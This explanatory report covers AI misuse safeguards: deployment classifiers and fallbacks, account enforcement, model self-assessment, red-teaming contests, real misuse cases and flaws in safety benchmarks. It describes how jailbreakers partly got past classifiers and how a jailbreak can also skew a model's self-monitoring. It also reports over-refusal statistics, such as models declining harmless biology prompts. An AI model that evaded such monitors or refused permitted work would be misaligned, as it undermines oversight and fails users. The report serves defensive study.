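Anthropic accepted many more false positives when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of vetted partners because of its hacking ability. To make the model available to everyone, Anthropic added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It also added classifiers to detect people using Fable 5's answers to train competing models or using the model to develop frontier AI.

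The cybersecurity safeguard again uses a probe followed by a classifier. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, the safeguard's training data included attacks from automated red-teamers and gave extra weight to long agent tasks. Anthropic considers such tasks the main route to widespread abuse.

As a precaution, Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls these requests the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A larger margin also makes weak jailbreaks less useful. Wording that makes requests seem slightly safer than they are may only unlock requests inside the margin, which were probably harmless anyway. An attacker needs a much more effective jailbreak to get seriously harmful help.

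Anthropic said at the end of June that all the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 so far were of this minor kind, including one that it had retrained a classifier to block. The company has an interest in that judgement, but it tried the reported case on other models and found that weaker ones could do the same work.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic divides requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
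|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems, stealing data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Simulated attacks, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as part of the safety margin |
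| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs, responding to an attack | Allow, with some blocks by mistake |

Some activities in the prohibited category also have legitimate uses. For example, defenders regularly practise evading security software. Anthropic prohibits such activities because it thinks they help attackers far more than defenders.

Under these categories, the classifiers should block the engineer who wants exploit code to test a company's own servers, because developing exploits is high-risk dual use. They should allow most of the response to a break-in, such as the investigation at Hugging Face in July. But the safety margin extends into the benign category, so the classifiers may still block a defender during an emergency.

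### Falling back to a weaker model

When a request in Anthropic's apps triggers one of these classifiers, the system sends it to a less capable model to answer and tells the user. This is called a fallback. When Fable 5 came out, the fallback model was Opus 4.8. The API blocks the request and returns a reason by default, but developers can turn on the fallback. At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average.

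A fallback makes false positives less costly, because someone with a harmless question still gets help from a capable model. It also limits what an attacker can get from a flagged request to whatever the weaker model would provide. That limit is only useful if the weaker model is safe enough to handle the request. Anthropic says that on hacking tests, Fable 5 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 because the classifiers consistently trigger. (Fallbacks can also distort scores on ordinary benchmarks, as *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports.)

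The classifiers may take some time to recognise a harmful task. On ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get in turning known flaws into working attacks, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. A model may therefore do some harmful work before the classifiers flag it, especially if the early steps look like ordinary programming. The test did not involve anyone trying to evade the classifiers.

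The wide margin caused the most trouble in biology. Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests at launch because it was unsure how to tell dangerous research from ordinary science. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that even the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback, although the same question soon received a normal answer.

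In August, Anthropic released a more precise biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company rewrote the constitution to set out harmless uses in detail and asked experts for comments. The company then generated new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. Questions about symptoms or lab results became much less likely to trigger a fallback. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

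Unlike a change of threshold, a better classifier can reduce false positives without letting more harm through. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5, reports a similar improvement in cybersecurity. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the new model was better at hacking, but its classifiers still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. Anthropic had made the classifiers more accurate, and had also narrowed what they were meant to block by allowing all users to look for security flaws in source code.

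### How well Fable 5's classifiers resist attack

Before the release of Fable 5, Anthropic ran a public contest with the security company Gray Swan. By 5 June it had drawn about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates at around 1,000 hours of work. Participants found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on specific tasks. However, they were attacking Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. A smaller private contest used Fable 5 itself, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded.

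Participants in these contests also could not run highly automated attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, as a real attacker might be able to. Anthropic's own automated attacker could go back or start again, and had up to 400 turns per task. It got Fable 5 to complete 5 percent of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57 percent for Opus 4.8 and 73 percent for Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. Many of these tasks were simple, so the 5 percent may not represent much danger.

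Specialists made faster progress than the contest participants. AISI's testers needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of a harmful agent task, but they could not reliably get it through a long one. These were interim results, and AISI was still working on the attack when Fable 5 came out. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying to adapt AISI's earlier automated method to nearly the same safeguards. It had some success with single questions but found no universal jailbreak.

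These results are consistent with Anthropic's expectation that the classifiers would withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make any that remain require enough time and resources that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. To do that, it has to link an attacker's many failed attempts, which a classifier that scores each exchange separately cannot do.

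## Enforcing the usage policy on accounts

A provider has to look at the account, or group of accounts, behind an attacker's attempts to connect them. Enforcement against accounts covers far more than weapons and hacking, including fraud, spam and political propaganda, but providers stop the model from responding only in a narrow set of cases.

### From a flag to a decision

Enforcement starts with a sign of possible misuse, and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several sources of such signs. Classifiers monitor traffic to the company's Claude models, each for a particular kind of harm. Software compares uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. Investigators look for unusual jumps in an account's activity, follow hacker forums, and compare outside reports of attacks with Anthropic's own records.

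The provider has to work out which conversations belong together. For some risks, Anthropic has a model summarise each interaction and then analyse the summaries for problems across the whole account. The company says this helps it find misuse that is visible only across many interactions, such as an automated propaganda campaign.

People cannot review everything, so some decisions are automatic. Anthropic's older statement *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* says that rules and thresholds trigger automated actions, while staff decide edge cases and audit the automated systems.

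When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic's mildest response is to add instructions that steer the model's reply, which leaves the account unaffected. It can also warn the user or restrict the account. For example, before releasing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found that the tool could help people send spam, so it built a way to turn the tool off for suspicious accounts. In severe cases, Anthropic closes the account. OpenAI may also ban a user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal, which is important because some flags are wrong.

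Reporting a user to the authorities is a separate decision from banning them and has a higher threshold. Because OpenAI notifies the police only of imminent and credible risks, it may ban a user over violence without telling anyone outside the company. That person can still commit the violence, and OpenAI can no longer see what they are planning. With a lower threshold, the police would learn about some of these users, but they would also receive more reports about people who were only angry or writing fiction.

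### Why patterns reveal more than single requests

A user might ask a model to write a friendly message to a stranger, translate it and improve a dating profile, which are all ordinary requests. If the same account produces 500 dating profiles under different names, along with a script that sends the messages, it is probably running a scam, though no single request would reveal this.

Attackers can also divide a task among several sessions or accounts. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A check on any one session would have covered only part of the attack.

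Looking at whole accounts also makes weak evidence more useful. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless conversations. An account with 100 harmless conversations will get one false flag on average. If the errors are independent, only about one such account in 290 will get five or more. Now suppose a scammer also has 100 conversations, of which 20 are harmful, and the classifier catches 78 percent of those. The scammer will get about 16 flags. Selecting accounts with at least five flags would almost certainly catch the scammer and few innocent users.

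In practice, however, false flags on the same account are not independent. A security professional who asks similar questions every day may get many of them for the same reason. An organisation with 100,000 harmless conversations a day would also get about 1,000 false flags if 1% were flagged. The provider therefore has to consider how much a customer uses the model and for what.

### Asking the model to assess its own conversations

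Since June 2026, Anthropic has also had flags from Claude's own assessment of each conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Right after Claude replies, the system adds a short instruction asking it to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation.

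Assessing a conversation this way takes little computation because the results of processing it are still in memory, whereas a separate classifier would have to read the whole conversation again. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, puts the added computation at less than 2 percent, compared with almost a quarter for some separate classifiers. It also says that users do not see the assessments and that the later conversation does not include them.

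According to the same article, Anthropic trained the model in two stages. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, applied the safety rules to conversations and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. Anthropic trained Claude only on the assessments, not the conversations, so that it would not learn to produce harmful material. Second, Anthropic used reinforcement learning, rewarding Claude for using the right format, identifying the harm correctly and giving a priority score close to the stronger model's.

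On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. The false positive rate was 1 percent.

These percentages measure agreement with a stronger classifier, which can be wrong. If both systems miss the same kind of fraud, the test does not count it as a miss. Some of the "false positives" may also be real misuse that the stronger classifier missed. Suppose the stronger classifier catches 80 percent of harmful conversations, and self-assessment catches 78 percent of the ones the stronger classifier catches. Self-assessment then catches at least 62 percent of all harmful conversations (0.80 × 0.78), and up to 82 percent if it also catches everything the stronger classifier misses. The published figures are not enough to determine where in that range the true rate lies.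 Training the model to agree with a stronger model may also raise its score more than it improves its ability to find misuse.

Two more results suggest that the method relies on a general understanding of harm. 凤凰网 reports that in a test of four model sizes, the smallest model caught about 16 percent of violations and the largest caught 96 percent, at the same false positive rate. When Anthropic also removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, the model still caught nearly as many cases of the removed kind. That would be useful when attackers invent a kind of misuse that no training set covers.

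The model's closeness to the conversation may also be a weakness. O'Shei (2026) points out in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a jailbreak which persuades the model to help may also affect its judgement of what it has just done. A separate classifier understands less of the context, but the jailbreak has not already worked on it. O'Shei expects companies to use both self-assessment and independent checks.

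Some evidence supports this concern. When Anthropic tested self-assessment as a live block, attackers' success rate fell only from 79 to 54 percent, according to 凤凰网. One reason is that attackers learn from a block which wording failed and can try another. Anthropic therefore uses the assessments for later review, which gives attackers no such feedback. This makes it harder for them to adapt, but a jailbreak could still happen to mislead the assessment too.

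Every night, the system groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to the safety team. In one investigation, the method found that a single API customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. Anthropic reported the customer to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US organisation that receives such reports. In September, the method led to a group that was using Claude to automate scams in which fraudsters win victims' trust before taking their money.

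Zhang and colleagues say self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods did not identify. This is better evidence of self-assessment's value than the 78 percent figure, because it concerns real customers and the company's other safeguards were already running. But a count above 100,000 also means that one customer broke the rules on a very large scale before anyone stopped it.

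### An espionage campaign already under way

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted a cyber espionage campaign. Suspected state-sponsored attackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to break into about thirty organisations. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the model carried out most of the operation on its own.

Anthropic stopped the attackers from using Claude only after they had begun trying to break into their targets' systems, so enforcement shortened the campaign but did not prevent it. It may still have hindered the attackers greatly, since they lost the agent that was doing most of their work. But closing an account cannot undo a successful intrusion or recover stolen data.

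The case also shows why fast review matters more when the misuser has an agent. A person who asks for advice still has to carry it out, which gives the provider some time to notice. An agent can act on each result immediately, so an end-of-day review may come after many steps of an attack.

Stopping one group did not keep the technique from spreading. By September 2026, Anthropic had found that criminal groups and hacktivists, who hack for political causes, were running similar campaigns.

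### Propaganda that did not depend on the model

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran. Each group was running an influence operation, a covert attempt to shape public opinion. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers both.

The Russian operators appear to have controlled a supposed research institute in Latin America called the Social Research Center. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, though they also seem to have tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) reports that the institute's local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. Much of what it published was their own research, not AI-generated text.

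According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign material. The exceptions included fake leaked documents.

By the time OpenAI announced the bans, the institute had hired staff and published research, and some of the operation's false claims had spread far enough to draw official denials. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on its scale for influence operations, the first it had disrupted at that level. The bans ended the operation's access to a writing tool but could not close the institute or withdraw the claims.

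OpenAI's investigation may have been more useful than the bans. The operators' reports to their superiors described what they were doing, and Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, says the reports gave information about campaigns that had not previously been attributed to Russia. OpenAI shared information about both operations with the authorities. The reports may overstate the campaigns' impact, since the operators had a reason to exaggerate their success to their superiors.

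The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). They posted more after the war between the United States and Iran began in 2026. They also used ChatGPT to write social media comments, which seem to have attracted little attention. The model was more central to this operation, so losing it probably hurt the operators more. But the articles had already appeared, and only the outlets that published them could take them down.

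### When banned users come back

A ban closes an account, but the person behind it may open another. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but the Russian operators it later banned had got around that block by using VPNs, services that hide a user's location.

Providers try to make it harder for banned users to return. They ban a user's other accounts and look for signs that a new account is fraudulent. Verified-user programmes also require proof of identity for access to the most permissive models. These measures should work best against people with few resources. A state agency can pay for new identities, or move to a model it runs itself, as Bianco says some banned attackers have done.

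Some attackers steal access to someone else's account instead of opening a new one. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports cases of misuse through business customers' stolen credentials. Such misuse is hard to detect without monitoring, because the account belongs to a legitimate organisation and has passed any identity check. Unusual behaviour may be the only clue. Banning the account would also cut off the victim, so the provider needs to tell the customer and help it remove the intruder.

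### Monitoring customers who do not want their data stored

To find patterns over several weeks, a provider has to keep data for that long. Many businesses do not want this. Banks, hospitals and law firms handle confidential information, and some operate under rules about who may see it. Providers have therefore offered zero data retention, under which they discard requests and replies after processing them. They can still check each request as it arrives, but they cannot later compare it with others.

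A mistake at Anthropic shows why keeping records is useful. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use turned off both the blocking of contractors' flagged requests and the logging of those flags, so nobody reviewed them. But Anthropic still had the transcripts, and later had a model check every message that people had sent while the setting was on.

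The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This result depends on how well the model picked out suspicious transcripts, but Anthropic could not have checked without the records.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it introduced a 30-day data retention rule, which it considered necessary for linking activity across sessions and accounts. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the rule hard to accept.

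Anthropic then developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers. It lets customers store their requests and the model's replies in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. For deployments through Amazon Bedrock and Google, the cloud company runs the safeguards instead.

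If the system detects a pattern, it alerts the customer's security team, and the customer's own staff investigate. Pogorelec reports that these alerts contain no prompts or responses, and that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can read the conversations. The system entered public beta in November 2026. Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 with zero retention, and so gave up some of the monitoring it had called necessary.

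This arrangement works well when a bank's employee misuses the model or someone steals the bank's credentials, because the bank wants to stop the misuse and its staff know which activity is normal. It would work less well if the customer itself were misusing the model, because the alerts would go to the people responsible. Anthropic can reduce that risk by limiting who may use the system. Even when every customer is honest, though, Anthropic's investigators can no longer read a suspicious conversation and recognise a method they have seen elsewhere.

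### The cases that nobody reports

Most public knowledge of real misuse comes from threat reports, in which providers describe operations they have disrupted. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance of dissidents and fake dating apps. The company says it chose the most notable and novel cases, which are not typical of misuse.

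Providers' reports rarely include ordinary cases, because providers do not select them, and cannot include misuse that providers failed to detect. A single case can establish that a kind of misuse happens and show how the attackers worked, but even a large collection of cases is not enough to estimate how common misuse is or what share of it providers stop.

A provider that finds 20 operations may have caught 80 percent of 25 or 10 percent of 200. The number found can also rise while misuse falls, if detection improves quickly enough. Self-assessment found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, so counts based on the other methods alone would have been too low.

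Apart from one case of illicit distillation (using a model's answers to train another model without permission), none of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved Fable or the company's Mythos-class models. This is encouraging, and strong safeguards may be part of the reason. But Fable 5 was available for less than three months of the reporting period, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, and the company may have missed some cases.

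A provider could roughly estimate how much misuse it misses by comparing two ways of finding it. Suppose self-assessment finds 100 accounts and investigators separately find 50, including 25 of the same ones. Self-assessment has found half of the accounts that investigators found. If it also finds half of all misusing accounts, there are 200 in total. The two methods together found 125, so they missed 75. This estimate assumes the methods fail independently. If both tend to miss the same careful attackers, as combined safeguards often do in tests, the number missed is higher than 75.

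## What one benchmark run measures

Providers' records leave out the misuse they miss, so people who want to know how well safeguards work often turn to benchmark runs. They may see only one number, such as an attack success rate of 2 percent. The following argument concludes that such a number, however good, is weak evidence of robustness, which means how far a safeguard keeps working when prompts, users, effort or time change:

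1. A score belongs to one configuration of the system and one grader.
2. The score contains chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on another try.
3. The test prompts are not the ones attackers will use.
4. The simulated user in the test is not the population of real users.
5. The system changes after the test.

Therefore, one run tells us little about general robustness.

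Each premise describes a separate gap between the test and real use, and closing one leaves the others open. For example, repeating a run 100 times would reduce the effect of chance, but the prompts would still be the same. A premise can also be true without mattering much. The importance of the first premise depends on how much scores change when testers use different settings or graders, and tests from 2026 provide a good deal of evidence about that.

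### What fixes a score

A tester has to make at least seven choices before a run can produce a number:

| Choice | What can differ |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Subject, language, number of messages, how openly harmful the requests are |
| System | The model alone, or the full product with its classifiers and any fallback |
| System prompt | The standing instructions the model receives before the user's message |
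| Sampling settings | How much randomness goes into each reply, and how long the model may reason |
| Grader | People, a language model, a panel of models or a list of key phrases |
| Scoring rule | What counts as a failure, and how to treat partial answers and repeated tries |
| Date | Which versions of the model and its classifiers were running |

A benchmark's name usually specifies only the prompts, so two scores under the same name may come from quite different measurements. XSTest, for example, checks whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* notes that HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, runs these prompts without a system prompt. In the original study, two people and a language model labelled the replies on a four-level scale.

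Changing only the system prompt can change a result almost completely. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 36 biology prompts under several system prompts. Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6 percent of the time under a neutral instruction to be helpful. It refused 86.7 percent of the time when instructed to decline anything that could help someone develop a harmful biological agent, and to refuse when in doubt. A company that builds a product on Nova Pro writes its own system prompt, so it couldn't use either figure to predict how often its product would refuse.

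The refusal rates of two Claude models in the same experiment varied much less, by at most 6.7 percentage points across the alternative system prompts. A filter in Anthropic's API blocked most of the refused requests, which probably explains the stability. The result therefore reflects Anthropic's service as a whole, not just Claude's refusal training.

Sampling settings can matter as much. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports that switching on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of attacks spread over several messages by about 45 percentage points in an otherwise identical test.

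The grader can also go wrong. In the system-prompt experiment, one of the three grading models labelled 58 percent of the replies it graded "non-responsive", including long technical answers. Without a system prompt, the model DeepSeek R1 had a refusal rate of 93.3 percent if non-responsive replies counted as refusals and 15.0 percent if they did not. The researchers found the fault by reading the replies and left that category out of their main figures. If they had published the 93.3 percent figure without checking, R1 would have appeared to be one of the strictest models in the test. Graders that work properly can still disagree about the same reply.

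### Counting partial answers

Suppose a tester gives ten harmful prompts to two models. Model A refuses six, partly answers three and fully answers one. Model B refuses seven and fully answers three. Their attack success rates depend on how the tester counts partial answers:

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| A partial answer is not a failure | 10% | 30% |
| A partial answer is half a failure | 25% | 30% |
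| A partial answer is a full failure | 40% | 30% |

Model A looks three times as safe as Model B under the first rule and less safe under the last, although each model's replies are the same under both. The right rule depends on what the partial answers contain. A partial answer may be harmless if it leaves out the dangerous step, but it may be as useful to an attacker as a full answer if it leaves out only a minor detail.

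Some benchmarks deal with this by setting a separate rule for each prompt. For *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote 500 harmful prompts, each with its own list of four to seven questions for judging the reply. This is more precise than asking a grader whether a reply seems harmful, but the score depends on whether the experts chose the right questions.

The choice of scoring rule can greatly change a model's measured failure rate. On the dual-use prompts in RefusalBench, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered fully 16.2 percent of the time and partly 64.3 percent of the time. If the model should have refused all of these prompts, its failure rate was 16 percent counting only full answers, or 81 percent counting partial answers as well.

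Across all models and prompts, the refusal rate was 30.2 percent counting only direct refusals and deflections. Adding non-responsive replies raised it to 31.5 percent, and adding partial answers as well raised it to 47.3 percent.

The paper also defines its strict refusal rate in three ways. The rate includes direct refusals and non-responsive replies in the methods section, direct refusals and deflections in the results section, and all three in the supplement. These different definitions are probably why DeepSeek R1's refusal rate on the harmless prompts is 0.4 percent in the main results but 11.9 percent in the supplement.

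Testers who try each prompt several times must decide how to combine the results. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) describes a test by Arena, a company that ranks AI models, of 15 open-weight models working as agents. Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and gave each model five tries at each one. On average, the models complied in about 15 percent of tries, which is the rate for someone who asks once. For someone who asks five times, the rate rises to 28.8 percent, because a request counts as a failure if the model complies in any of the five tries.

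Agents may also refuse too late. Arena found that in 29.5 percent of cases, the model refused only after taking some action. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that on most of the company's biology benchmarks, more than half of the refusals came after the model had started its analysis. In the median such case, it had already run four commands. A grader that reads only the final message would count all of these runs as refusals, whatever the commands had done.

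### Two scores for Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, when Claude Fable 5's classifiers blocked a question, testers using the API could either count it as wrong or have the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answer it.

The testing company Vals AI published two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the model scored 93.18 percent and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, but scored 55.56 percent and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures.

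Together, the two scores give a lower limit on Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered itself, which neither score measures directly. If both scores come from the same set of answers, the gap of 37.62 points consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right. Fable 5 therefore answered at most 62.38 percent of the questions. It got 55.56 percent of the full set right, so its accuracy on the questions it answered was at least 89 percent (55.56 ÷ 62.38).

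The higher score is closer to what users of Anthropic's own apps experience, and the lower score is closer to what a developer gets through the API without the fallback. Neither score measures what the underlying model could do without its classifiers.

Counting refusals as failures lowered the Vals Index, the company's overall score, only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. A broad average can therefore hide a very large effect on one subject.

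Other testers handled the problem differently. Artificial Analysis (2026) included the fallback answers, which affected about 8 percent of tasks, and published a combined score that put Fable 5 first. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long agent tasks, reported separate results for the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone. Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of these, close to the 23.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On all tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.0 percent and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0 percent. The ARC Prize Foundation did not run its verified tests, because Anthropic's data retention rule would have exposed its private questions.

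The published score sometimes belongs to a system that most people cannot use. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored 84 to 93 percent on the programming test ProgramBench, but Fable 5's classifiers block the tasks. If the fallback is on, a Fable 5 user would instead get answers from Opus 4.8, which scored 79 to 88 percent.

The date of a run also matters. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) still lists the GPQA score of 93.18 percent, but the model now ranks tenth of 138 because newer models have scored higher. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that after Anthropic added a new cybersecurity classifier, the model scored about 10 points lower on a software engineering test than it had in June.

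The same problem arose with Fable 5.1 in September, when 195 of 262 SRE Bench tasks involved a fallback model. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 22.90 percent with fallback and 10.69 percent if those tasks count as failures. This time Vals AI used Opus 5 as a fallback as well as Opus 4.8, so its June and September scores "with fallback" describe different configurations.

### Why refusal rate misranks models

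A high refusal rate on a safety test may mean that a model refuses dangerous requests specifically, or only that it refuses many requests of any kind. Weidener and colleagues designed RefusalBench to distinguish the two. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each, which differ mainly in the target protein. The target is an ordinary human protein in the harmless version, a protein from a dangerous pathogen in the borderline version, and either a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens in the dual-use version.

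The team gave all 141 prompts to 19 models in May 2026, with five tries per prompt and the same short system prompt. Strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1 percent for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6 percent for Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5 percent of the harmless prompts and 95.3 percent of the dual-use ones, so it hardly distinguished between them, even though a ranking by refusal rate would make it the safest model in the test.

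The researchers therefore calculate a measure called Youden's J, which comes from medical testing:

J = (refusal rate on dangerous prompts) − (refusal rate on harmless prompts)

A model that refuses everything gets 1 − 1 = 0, and a model that answers everything gets 0 − 0 = 0. Only a model that refuses every dangerous prompt and answers every harmless one gets 1. The results for five of the models, with dual-use prompts as the dangerous ones, are:

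| Model | Refused overall | Refused, harmless | Refused, dual-use | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |

Grok 4.20 has the highest J of all 19 models but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. The overall refusal rate rose by about 16 percentage points from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7, but nearly all the additional refusals were of harmless prompts. Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt, so someone who looked only at the overall rate might wrongly conclude that Anthropic had made the model safer.

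J also has a weakness, because it depends on someone's judgement of which prompts are dangerous. The dual-use prompts in RefusalBench have a legitimate research purpose. One asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step towards an antidote. Refusing that request counts as a success under J, though many biologists would call it a mistake. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that experts would have to review the prompts to determine which refusals were justified.

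The team also wrote 15 prompts that openly ask for help with harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused these 96 percent of the time. When J is calculated with these as the dangerous prompts, Gemini's score rises from 0.13 to 0.92, while GPT-5.4 Mini's falls from 0.38 to 0.06. A model can refuse openly harmful requests without being cautious about research on dangerous proteins, and the reverse is also possible.

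The online leaderboard, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, uses the 15 openly harmful prompts and describes the result as the paper's headline measure, although the paper mainly uses the dual-use prompts. As a result, Gemini 3.1 Pro is third on the leaderboard but eighth in the paper. When the team added Claude Opus 4.8 to the leaderboard on 29 May, it also had to replace two of the three models on its grading panel because it had lost access to them. The team warns readers to be careful when comparing results across the two panels.

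None of these prompts was an attempt to get around a safeguard. A high J is therefore evidence that a model handles ordinary requests sensibly, but it does not measure resistance to jailbreaks.

### What a composite score hides

Artificial Analysis tried to cover both ordinary requests and attacks with its Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public tests with one of its own, which checks whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. One of the public tests is a version of FORTRESS, which pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless one, according to Scale Labs.

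The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers, giving more weight to refusals. It covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns. Artificial Analysis left out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. This avoids much of RefusalBench's difficulty in deciding which requests a model should refuse. But a high score is not evidence of how a model handles the omitted subjects, or dual-use requests like the one for exploit code.

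Two very different models can get the same composite score. Suppose, for illustration, that the score is a simple average with 70 percent of the weight on refusals:

- A strict model refuses 95 percent of harmful requests and answers 60 percent of harmless ones: 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 60 = 84.5
- A more permissive model refuses 80 percent and answers 95 percent: 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 95 = 84.5

The permissive model lets through four times as many harmful requests as the strict one, which refuses eight times as many harmless ones. A school might prefer the first and a research laboratory the second, but neither could use the composite score to choose. Artificial Analysis also charts the refusal rate separately, so readers can see part of the difference there.

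Averaging across kinds of harm hides weaknesses in the same way. A model that resists requests about weapons but helps with cyberattacks could get the same average score as one with the opposite faults. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* avoids this by listing results for each kind of harm separately. For Gemini 4 Neon, it gives a 5.7 percent chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards on chemical weapons and a 6.2 percent chance for biological weapons. These figures are easier to interpret because each covers one subject and the tracker defines what it measures.

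Adding tests to a composite may provide less information than expected. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. Benchmarks that measure the same factor partly duplicate one another. If models differ in three main ways, a single number cannot describe all three.

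The Safety Index also compares different kinds of system. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers. The company wants to simulate what a motivated misuser could do, and such a person would run an open-weight model without classifiers. But a business that offers the same model behind a good classifier has a safer system than the one Artificial Analysis tested.

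### When a documented score is enough

These problems come largely from poor reporting. If testers published their prompts, settings, graders and scoring rules, readers would mostly know what each score meant. For several purposes, a well-documented score is enough.

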